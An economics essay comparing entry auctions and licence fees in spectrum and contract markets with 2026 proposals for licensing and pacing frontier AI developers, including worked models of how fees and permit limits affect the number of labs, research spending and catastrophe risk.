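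Sealed bids do not help if preparing one is too expensive. When Britain sold regional television franchises in 1991, it required bidders to submit detailed programming plans for each region. The existing broadcaster in the Midlands realised that nobody else had prepared a plan for the region and won with a bid of a twentieth of a penny per head. Several other regions sold for between £9 and £16 per head. Koutroumpis and Cave (2018), in *Auction design and auction outcomes*, also found that auction design affected prices in two decades of spectrum auctions across 85 countries.

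A shortage of bidders can reduce the government's revenue without reducing the number of competitors afterwards. This happened in Switzerland, which still sold all four licences. Turkey did worse in 2000, when it sold two licences one after the other and made the price of the first the minimum for the second. One firm bid more for the first licence than it could have been worth if a rival held the second. Nobody would pay that much for the second licence, so the winner did not have to compete with another new licence holder.

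Firms can also begin to collude during the auction. When Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in 1999, every new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. A 10 percent increase on 18.18 million is almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil understood this as an offer to split the market. It bid 20 million on the cheaper blocks and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds.

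### Did high payments reduce investment?

In ESB, Offerman and Potters compared second-generation mobile licences within the European Union. A representative package of phone services cost about €750 a year in the four countries with the most expensive licences and €550 in the four with the cheapest. Simple comparisons like this seem to support the operators, but the high phone prices may have caused the high licence prices, because operators will pay more for a licence where customers will pay more for calls.

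The largest study of investment comes from the research arm of GSMA, a trade association whose members pay for spectrum. GSMA Intelligence (2019) used data on 229 operators in 64 countries from 2010 to 2017. It concluded that high spectrum costs had slowed the spread of new networks and made connections slower, but the evidence on consumer prices was inconclusive. *The impact of spectrum prices* (GSMA, 2019) adds that spectrum cost almost three times as much in developing countries as in developed ones, relative to expected revenue. Borrowing limits could explain why large payments would do more damage in developing countries.

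The association describes the link as causal, but the same research found that networks also spread faster where governments released more spectrum and released it earlier. Holding spectrum back both raises its price and slows down networks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the payment from the effect of scarcity.

Other studies disagree or measure something else, and GSMA's technical report, *Impact of spectrum prices on consumers*, lists several. Kuroda and Baquero (2017) found that auctions reduced the take-up of 3G by 2 to 9 percent in 47 countries between 2000 and 2008. Cambini and Garelli (2017) found no significant correlation between spectrum fees and the industry's revenue in 24 mostly developed countries, though revenue is a different measure from investment. Madden and colleagues (2014) found that auctions made a new firm more likely to enter the market. Kuś, who studied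 Poland's auction of 4G licences, judged both the theory and the earlier evidence inconclusive.

*The Impact of Spectrum Prices in the Telecommunication Sector on Network Investments* (Saringkarnpoonperm, Khemakongkanonth and Srinuan, 2024) finds that past capital spending was a significant influence on investment in 13 countries between 2013 and 2022. An operator that builds slowly after an expensive auction may therefore have been building slowly before it.

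The value of spectrum also changes after firms have paid for it. GSMA's *Global Spectrum Pricing* (2025) reports that operators' monthly revenue per megahertz per connection fell from $0.37 in 2014 to $0.12 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Part of the fall may reflect operators acquiring more spectrum. Still, a firm that had expected this revenue to stay at its 2014 level would have paid far too much, and its lenders might then have refused to finance further building.

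The evidence therefore suggests that large payments can reduce investment, but it is too weak to show by how much.

### Whether the best firms win

An auction could still be worthwhile if it gave licences to the best firms. McAfee argues that standard auctions of a right to compete tend not to do this reliably, because each firm bids what a licence would be worth to it if it were the weakest winner, and that value is not necessarily higher for a better firm (see "Auctioning the places").

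This concern grew out of the US mobile-phone auctions of the 1990s. The government limited how much spectrum each firm could hold, so up to four new networks would have to compete with two existing ones. Each new network needed antennas every few miles across most of the country, and some observers doubted that the market could support them all. McAfee notes that the high prices firms paid suggest this fear was unfounded, so the argument describes a risk rather than an observed failure. The argument does not favour lotteries either. The government had earlier given away some cellular licences at random, and McAfee sees little reason to think that later trading moved them to the right owners.

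When a government auctions a single licence, the most efficient firm values it most. *Do Auctions Select Efficient Firms?* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2010) argues that an auction of several licences can select less efficient firms, because each firm would prefer to compete against inefficient rivals.

Existing firms may also bid to keep others out. If a monopolist earns 100 and would earn 30 after a newcomer arrived, it will pay up to 70 for a new licence. A newcomer that would also earn 30 will pay only up to 30. But when there are several existing firms, each would rather let another pay to keep the newcomer out. In McAfee's models of such industries, extra capacity goes to newcomers or to the smallest firms. Consistent with this prediction, existing mobile operators in Hong Kong opposed an auction of new spectrum, while firms hoping to enter the market supported it.

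### Bidding for the right to bid

Highway departments in Oklahoma and Texas let any contractor bid for bridge work. Working out what a job will cost is expensive, and contractors must decide whether to spend that money before they know if they can win. Bhattacharya and colleagues used data from these contracts to estimate what would happen if the departments first auctioned a fixed number of rights to bid.

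Free entry leaves the number of bidders to chance, whereas an entry auction fixes it. If four contractors each enter with a probability of one half, two will enter on average, but exactly two will enter only 37.5 percent of the time. Sometimes nobody will bid, and sometimes all four will pay to prepare bids when two would have been enough.

Free entry has an advantage when contractors have a fairly good but imperfect idea of their own costs. If three have reason to expect low costs, it may be worth having all three bid, and free entry allows this. If contractors know almost nothing about their costs beforehand, their decisions to enter reveal little, so it is better to fix the number of bidders. If they know their costs exactly, only the cheapest contractor should enter, and auctioning a single place ensures this.

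For a typical contract in the data, the entry auction would reduce the total of the winner's construction cost and all the bidders' entry costs by 2.4 percent, and the department's own cost by the same proportion. Setting the best possible maximum price, a more common way to improve an auction, would save the department only 0.03 percent. On a $10 million contract, the department would save about $240,000 with the entry auction and $3,000 with the maximum price.

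These savings are predictions from a model, because the departments never held such an auction. Bhattacharya and colleagues assumed that every contractor pays its entry bid, even if it wins no place, and that the department subsidises the entry costs of those admitted. They also assumed that contractors do not collude, which may be optimistic given what happened in the spectrum auctions.

*Selective entry and auction design* (Sweeting and Bhattacharya, 2015) compares ways to sell an asset. When bidders know nothing about its value before entering, an entry auction raises only slightly more revenue than free entry. The advantage grows when bidders with higher values are more likely to enter. In that case, letting bidders decide in turn whether to enter can also raise more than free entry, and the best design depends on how much they know about the asset's value beforehand. These results come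 mostly from one set of numerical assumptions.

### How these markets differ from a research race

A mobile licence gives its owner a share of a market, so even the operator with the second-best network earns money from its customers. A contestant in a research tournament usually gets nothing for finishing second, so the right to enter is worth only the chance of winning the prize.

Collusion would also differ, since phone companies can collude by charging more and contestants by doing less research. Suppose two equal firms compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. Each would normally spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. If both spent only 10, each would expect a profit of 40. But a firm that expected its rival to spend 10 could spend about 22 and expect a profit of about 47, so each firm is tempted to break the agreement. Phone companies can punish a rival's price cut the following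 month, but contestants in a single tournament have no later round in which to retaliate.

Borrowing limits matter in both settings. If each of these two firms can raise only 40 and must pay 25 to enter, it has 15 left for research, and total effort falls from 50 to 30. Both still want to enter, because each expects a profit of 10 after the fee. In the simple theory, a fee doesn't affect research if everyone still enters. Here that is true only for fees up to 15, and any amount above 15 reduces each firm's research spending by the same amount.

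Bridge building resembles a tournament more closely in that a single firm wins the contract. But a losing contractor has paid only to prepare its bid, because the main work is done after the contract is awarded. In a research tournament, every contestant does the work before the winner is chosen. Turning a contestant away therefore saves much more than the cost of a bid, but the sponsor may also lose the best design.

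## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

None of the proposals for frontier AI described below would auction a fixed number of places for developers, as governments have done with the right to run mobile-phone networks. "Licence" can mean several things in this debate. A regulator may license every developer that meets its safety conditions, and may charge licence holders a fee to cover its costs. It may issue a fixed number of permits to develop frontier AI, or it may limit total computing power and let developers trade permits to use it. Only the sale of a fixed number of developer permits would be an entry auction of the kind that Fullerton and McAfee studied.

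### Licences for anyone who qualifies

By January 2024, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences for advanced AI models. Smith explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a government could require a licence at any of three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it. A licence for release alone would come too late if someone stole the model during training.

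In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI proposes an independent US regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train any model with more than 10^25 basic calculations. Data centres that can do more than 10^17 calculations a second would need another, and firms that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. A data centre doing 10^17 calculations a second would take more than three years to do 10^25, so the scheme would cover many firms that could not compete at the frontier.

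ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests that the regulated firms could fund the regulator through fees, as drug companies help fund the US Food and Drug Administration. It does not say how much they would pay. It sets no limit on the number of licences, so any qualified firm could enter, but no firm could build AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, which it would ban.

A flat annual license charge is an entry fee, but one that rises with computing power is a charge on effort. A tournament sponsor sets an entry fee according to what a place is worth to contestants, whereas a regulator that recovers its costs sets the fee according to what inspections cost. If inspections cost $100 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $20 million. If two of them leave and the cost stays the same, the other three pay about $33 million each.

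Developers have also made proposals. Anthropic (2026) called in June for compulsory testing, outside evaluators and disclosure of risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover models above the same threshold of 10^25 calculations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay a dangerous release.

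Under OpenAI's blueprint from the same month, a federal agency would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing. This is a good argument for a fee like ControlAI's, because the regulator's income could grow with its work. But a regulator with about five large payers might hesitate to shut one down.

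### Approval without a licensing law

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August officials reportedly completed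 a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it.

Developers pay no fee under this system, and nothing limits their number. Their burden is delay, which raises no money for the government. The two cases show that a leading developer cannot count on releasing a model without official consent. Unlike an ordinary licence, however, this system has no published conditions that a firm can try to meet. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of a law, which would let a president approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

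Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were also unhappy about the secrecy. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to release the framework.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page agreement calls for companies to set up four layers of safety checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding". Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. It sets no entry fee and does not exclude any developer. It mentions future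 laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### Permits for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a system modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it, some or all by auction. The number of permits a developer needed would depend on an independent assessment of its safeguards.

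If permits cost $1 million each and a training run used 10 units of computing power, a developer with strong safeguards might need 0.8 permits per unit and pay $8 million, while one with weak safeguards might need 1.5 and pay $15 million. These figures are illustrative, because Christoph gives no price. Permit revenue would fund audits and safety work in countries that cannot now afford them.

The scheme limits total effort and charges for each unit of it, but it does not set the number of contestants, so an auction of these permits would not be an entry auction. If the cap allowed ten such training runs, ten developers could each do one, or a single developer could buy enough permits for all ten.

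Christoph argues that computing power is easy to regulate because cloud companies already measure it and bill for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe several problems with counting the computing power used to train a model. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, or one model may generate the data used to train another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count those calculations. The total may also be a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 calculations in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to regulate by a measure such as annual research spending.

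A regulator could avoid the counting problem by requiring permits for all computing power, but developers would then also have to buy permits for the computing power they use to serve customers. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold. Random audits and rising penalties would have to make splitting more expensive than buying permits.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose regulating only the computing power used to run models for customers, because they consider a cap on development too harmful to research. Each large user would receive tradable allowances in proportion to its recent use and an efficiency benchmark. The allowances would be free, since companies might move abroad if they had to buy them. An efficient company could sell its surplus allowances to an inefficient one.

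Even free allowances act as a charge on use, because a company that uses an allowance can't sell it. In one version of Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company that pays 0.01 per unit of computing power uses 10 units. If allowances trade at 0.03 per unit, each unit effectively costs 0.04 and the company uses only 5, regardless of how many allowances it received. But the model treats the number of allowances as fixed, while under the actual proposal a company that cut its use would receive fewer later, so the real reduction in use would probably be smaller.

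Bornstein and Bedi also review other ways to charge AI companies. One is a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, intended to reduce pollution. A data centre that drew 1 gigawatt all year would pay about $456 million. Another proposal, closer to an entry fee, is a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. A safe developer would lose nothing by entering, provided it could raise the money.

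### Limits on pace

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, suggests four ways to slow AI development without charging companies for it. The simplest is a temporary pause. The second would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The third would require companies to do their AI research with models at least nine months old. The fourth would limit the risk each company may create, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this the best option if a government can run it well.

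None of these options restricts the number of developers, so a limit on each company's risk does not by itself limit the total risk. The AI Futures Project's example has three frontier companies. If each stayed at the 1 percent limit for 18 months and their risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. With six companies, it would be 66 percent. To control the total, a regulator would have to either restrict entry or lower the limit whenever a company joined.

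*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None is a fee or a cap on the number of developers. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. ControlAI's stricter proposal would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems at all.

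### Why nobody bids for a place

A government could also limit the number of developers directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses having the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a single joint project. Governments would choose who took part, so there would be no bidding.

An auction of places would come after frontier developers had already spent billions, whereas a firm that lost a mobile-phone spectrum auction had usually not yet built the network it wanted the spectrum for. If a government auctioned four places among five existing labs, the loser would have to abandon work it had already paid for, and if it auctioned five, nobody would need to bid.

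The table shows who would pay under the main schemes and where each stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Who would pay | Limit on the number of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulated firms; no amount stated | None | Proposal |
| US model reviews | Nobody | None | No licensing law behind them |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | Signed, voluntary |
| Christoph | Buyers of permits; no price stated | None, but a cap on computing power | Proposal |
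| Bornstein and Bedi | Firms that need extra allowances; market price | None | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project | Nobody | None | Proposal |
| Amodei | No fee among the five elements | None | Outline for a law |

Other measures before Congress include a June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which covers transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Center for American Progress also cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks. But Stanton (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation had largely stalled.

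### The dispute over licensing

Critics worry that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that complex or overbroad rules could keep a few firms dominant. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

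One reply is to exempt small developers, as Anthropic's thresholds would. Paperwork costs also matter less at the frontier than elsewhere. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to nearly $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, excluding certification and some other costs. That could hurt a start-up, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A long wait for approval or an unpublished standard is a more serious barrier, especially for a newcomer without government contacts. The objection is therefore stronger against the current US reviews than against a licence with clear public conditions.

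Opponents also fear that restrictions would help China. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson gave this warning in September while arguing against a moratorium and for leaving safety to the companies. The AI Futures Project replies that the US lead leaves some time to spare. It puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Slowing down while improving security could even increase the lead by making theft harder.

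These estimates are uncertain, and they support only a temporary slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks that US restrictions could gain at most about a year unless China acts similarly. The objection is also weaker against a licence that requires good security than against a cap on computing power, since a secure lab is harder to copy.

Legal authority may be the biggest obstacle in the near term. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, although some measures might need Congress. A commenter on its blog objected that nobody has used existing laws this way. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government direct factories to produce more of something in an emergency, and using it to make data centres produce less would invite a court challenge. The commenter added that writing a rule usually takes 12 to 24 months, after which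 a judge could suspend it.

A new law would remove most of this objection, and both Amodei and the Center for American Progress want one. The think tank's proposal would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Stanton reports that Democrats, whose leaders support legislation, will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 but may meet resistance from the White House. A permit auction would almost certainly need its own law, since the US government could not auction spectrum until Congress allowed it in 1993.

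## What fees or permits would do to the number of AI developers and their spending

To see how large a fee would have to be to drive out a frontier developer, suppose five equal labs compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth $100 billion. Each lab sees which others have entered before it decides how much to spend on research. Amounts in this example and its variations are in billions of dollars.

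| Fee | Labs that stay | Research per lab | Total research | Fee income | Profit per lab after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 80 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 24 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 24 | 13 |

A fee below 4 changes neither the number of labs nor their research, because every lab still makes a profit after paying it. At a fee of 5, one lab leaves. If the labs could not see each other's decisions, an average of between four and five would enter at that fee, and total research would be about 77. A fee that only covers the cost of inspections would have no effect here. In the earlier illustration, five developers shared a $100 million bill and each paid 0.02. A fee would have to be 200 times that to make one of these labs leave.

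If the government instead auctions three places at a uniform price, the winners pay 11.1 each, or 33.3 in total, and spend the remaining 66.7 of the prize's value on research. A fee of 8 also leaves three labs spending the same amount on research, but they keep some of the profit.

In an all-pay auction, by contrast, total research spending averages 100 whether there are five equal labs or two, so selling only two permits would raise average spending per lab from 20 to 50. The permits would sell for nothing, since neither holder expects a profit. Even a small fee would keep out all but one lab, because once one had entered, no other would pay anything to compete with it.

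Frontier AI probably lies between these two forms, since more computing power helps a lab but doesn't guarantee success. A lab will pay less to take part when spending does more to decide who wins. If the chance of winning depended on spending raised to the power of 1.2, a place among five labs would be worth 0.8 instead of 4.

### A prize that the regulator does not set

A tournament sponsor that cut the field from five labs to two could keep total research at 80 by raising the prize to 160. A regulator does not control the prize, so if it limits the number of labs in a lottery contest, total research falls.

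The regulator may also badly misjudge the size of the prize. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had valued the company at $965 billion. This figure includes its existing business, so it doesn't measure the prize, but it suggests that $100 billion could be far too low. If the prize were $1,000 billion, a place among five labs would be worth $40 billion, and a fee of $12 billion would drive none of them out. An auction of three places would limit the number of labs to three whatever the size of the prize.

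Gan assumes that every lab, including those that lose the race, keeps an enterprise value equal to a third of the prize unless there is a catastrophe. Adding this amount to the example raises the value of a place to 37.3 with five labs, 39.6 with four, 44.4 with three and 58.3 with two. A fee of 37 would then keep all five labs in the race, but a fee of 45, about a fifth higher, would leave only two. Gan's model has no entry fee, so this result is inferred from one of its assumptions, but it is a strong reason to sell a fixed number of permits if the number of labs is what matters.

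### When the regulator wants less research

A sponsor wants more research, but a regulator worried about safety may want less. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly. The goal is to slow each company, not to reduce the number of companies.

An entry fee of 12 cuts total research by 37.5 percent, but each of the two remaining labs does 56 percent more than before. The fee reduces the danger if every unit of research is equally dangerous, whoever does it, but increases it if the danger depends on how fast the leading lab advances. In that second case, selling two permits would also increase the danger if the labs compete in an all-pay auction, because the average highest effort is greater with two labs than with five.

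A charge on research itself avoids this problem. Suppose the regulator charges 0.6 for every 1 that a lab spends on research. All five labs stay, each cuts its research from 16 to 10, and the total falls to 50, the same as with an entry fee of 12. The charge raises 30, and each lab still makes a profit of 4. The charge would also reduce research in an all-pay auction, where the average total would fall from 100 to 62.5. Permits for computing power, like those Christoph proposes, have a similar effect.

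Because the regulator wants labs to spend less, it must also be careful about which lab it removes. Barring a dominant lab from an all-pay auction can make its rivals spend more in total, a result known as the exclusion principle.

### Labs that have already committed their money

Frontier labs have committed large sums before any government has offered them a permit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended stock-market filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this total, $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of September 30, 2026. The computing will also serve customers, so these figures overstate what the company will spend on research.

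Not all of the money is a sunk cost. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments in an earlier version of the filing, about a quarter of the total at that time, had conditions or termination rights. Anthropic might also be able to resell capacity it no longer needed. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total.

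Sunk costs make established labs much harder to drive out. Suppose each of the five labs in the example has already spent 10 of its planned 16 and cannot recover it. Each lab expects winnings of 20 and needs to spend only 6 more, so it will pay a fee of up to 14 to stay in. A fee of 5 then drives nobody out, and total research remains 80. To leave only two labs, the fee would have to exceed 21.1 instead of 11.1.

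A newcomer has no such commitments. If the fifth lab has not yet spent anything, it expects a profit of only 4, so a fee of 5 keeps it out. The four established labs pay the fee and continue.

The difference is larger if the newcomer is also less efficient. If research costs it 20 percent more than it costs the others, and nobody has made any commitments yet, the newcomer expects a profit of only 0.6, while the four established labs expect 5.3 each. A fee of 1 keeps it out, but total research falls only from 76.9 units to 75, because the newcomer would have done little and the others do more without it. As critics of licensing fear, such a fee protects established labs while barely slowing the race.

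Raising the money may also be harder for a newcomer. Anthropic announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in a single funding round. A $5 billion fee would have taken less than 8 percent of that, but it might be more than a new company could raise in total.

If fees or permits drive out three of the five established labs and those labs sell their computing power, research becomes cheaper for the other two. In a lottery contest, the two spend 50 in total whatever research costs, so if that cost falls by 37.5 percent, they can do as much research as all five did before. A regulator that wants less research would therefore have to control what happens to the computers as well as who holds a permit.

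### Rivals outside the regulator's reach

A fee can also let labs that don't have to pay it win the race. This could happen if two of the five labs are abroad and the regulator can charge only the other three.

| Fee on domestic labs | Domestic labs | Foreign labs | Total research | Chance that a foreign lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 75 | 50% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 66.7 | 67% |
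| 12 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

Only the domestic labs pay the fee, so they leave first. At a fee of 12, a single remaining domestic lab would also leave, because with two foreign rivals it would expect a profit of just 11.1 before the fee. The foreign labs would then each spend 25 instead of 16. Auctioning two domestic places would guarantee that two domestic labs remained, but foreign labs would still face no limit.

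New foreign labs might also replace those that leave. If entering costs a foreign lab 3, it would not join the original five labs, because a place among six is worth only 2.8. If a fee drives out one domestic lab, a place among five is worth 4, so the foreign lab enters and total research returns to 80.

A model published by RAND, a research organisation, suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour faster development, although the model leaves out much of the real competition. The essay that Axios describes therefore recommends a deal between all the major powers. If every country charged its own labs, this would avoid the problem in the table, but it would need the same kind of agreement.

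### More labs and faster research

Three models of how competition between AI developers affects the risk of catastrophe were published in 2026. None of the results described here includes an entry fee, so any conclusion about fees is an inference from results about the number of labs or their incentives.

Gan models the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning the prize, but faster development leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

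A lab slows down only if the reduction in danger is large enough. Gan calls the amount it requires the racing hurdle and measures it by how much total hazard would fall if every lab took another month. With N labs, the hurdle is

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · Π/(Π + N · B).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize, B is the enterprise value that each lab keeps, and κ measures how much a head start matters. In Gan's calibration, r is 0.25 percent, Π is three times B, and κ is 0.075 per month, which means that a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. The table gives the results, with the hurdle for five labs calculated from the same formula.

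| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four or five labs, each lab uses all its computing power for capability research except the 5 percent set aside for safety. The probabilities are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent probability for three labs from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for capability research.

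In the lottery contest, each lab does more research when it has fewer rivals, but in Gan's model it does less. The difference comes from what discourages a lab from doing research. In the lottery contest, research costs money, and its price is the same however many rivals the lab has. In Gan's model, the main deterrent is danger, and each lab counts only the danger it adds itself. In the main version of the model, the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. Each lab therefore counts half the danger if there are two labs but only a fifth if there are five, so a lab with more rivals has less reason to hold back.

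If a fee or permit limit changed only the number of labs, the table implies that going from five labs to four would not change the probability of catastrophe. Going from five to three would lower it by 6 percentage points, and going from five to two would lower it by 28. Most of the benefit comes from going from three labs to two, but the third lab is also the most expensive to drive out with a fee.

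Limiting speed directly works much better in the model. If three labs all adopt the research share that is best for them jointly, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. If this rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the probability is 47 percent, which is still lower than with two labs racing. Halving the advantage of a head start lowers the probability with three labs to 49 percent.

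The comparison also assumes that the remaining labs get no more computing power. If two of four labs closed and the other two took over their computers, each would have twice as much. In Gan's model, doubling computing power speeds up research by about 41 percent at the same research share, which would offset some of the benefit of having fewer labs.

How a lab pays the fee could also matter. A fee paid in advance from the lab's own funds does not change its later choices. But a lab that borrows the money and must repay it out of its future enterprise value has less to lose in a catastrophe and depends more on winning the prize. If repayments halved the enterprise value of each of three labs, Gan's formula would give a hurdle of 10.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent, enough to push their research to the 95 percent limit. This is again an inference, but it means that an expensive permit bought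 with borrowed money could make its holders more reckless.

### When an extra lab slows the others

Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger at a given pace, whatever the number of other labs. This seems more realistic if the main danger is that a lab loses control of its own model, since a new competitor would not make that model any safer. With the danger per lab set at its level in the three-lab case, the hurdle becomes

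3r + 3κ · (1 − 1/N) · Π/(Π + N · B).

When another lab joins, two terms in this formula move in opposite directions. The term 1 − 1/N is the chance that somebody else wins the prize, and as it rises, each lab can improve its chances more by speeding up. The last term is the share of a lab's expected value that comes from the prize instead of its ordinary business. Because each lab is now less likely to win, that share falls and speed becomes less important.

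The hurdle is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. A fourth or fifth lab therefore makes the others slow down slightly. Total danger still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which run from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

The hurdle is the same with five labs as with two, so cutting the field from five to two would not change how fast each lab worked. It would still reduce the total hazard by 60 percent, because there would be three fewer sources of danger. A permit limit would help in both versions, but for different reasons.

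### Paying to join a race that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first but leaves less for safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

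The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which they race to achieve AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. With fewer firms, the expected value is positive. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

A numerical example illustrates how this could affect a permit auction. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, including those that stayed out. If the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, the winner expects to gain 75 − 50 = 25. If competition raises the risk to 40 percent, the winner expects 60 − 80 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if two rivals are going to race anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 80. Joining as an equal third competitor gives it a one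 in three chance of winning an expected 60, which is worth 20 and reduces its expected loss to 60.

Ignoring research costs and any effect on the overall risk, the firm would pay up to 20 to enter a race that it wishes would not happen. High bids for permits would therefore not show that the race was worth having. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that firms can invest in a race despite an expected loss, under conditions it calls the "suicide region". It also finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first, and that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. Unlike an entry fee, liability costs a firm more if it behaves dangerously.

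A fee also takes money that a firm could spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, so a fee that left only a few firms might make AGI less safe by shrinking their budgets. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government could do this by selling a few permits and spending the proceeds on safety research for the winners.

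The result about spreading resources over more firms assumes the industry's total resources stay fixed, as they might in a merger. A fee that closes a lab could instead remove its staff and computers from the race, or send them abroad.

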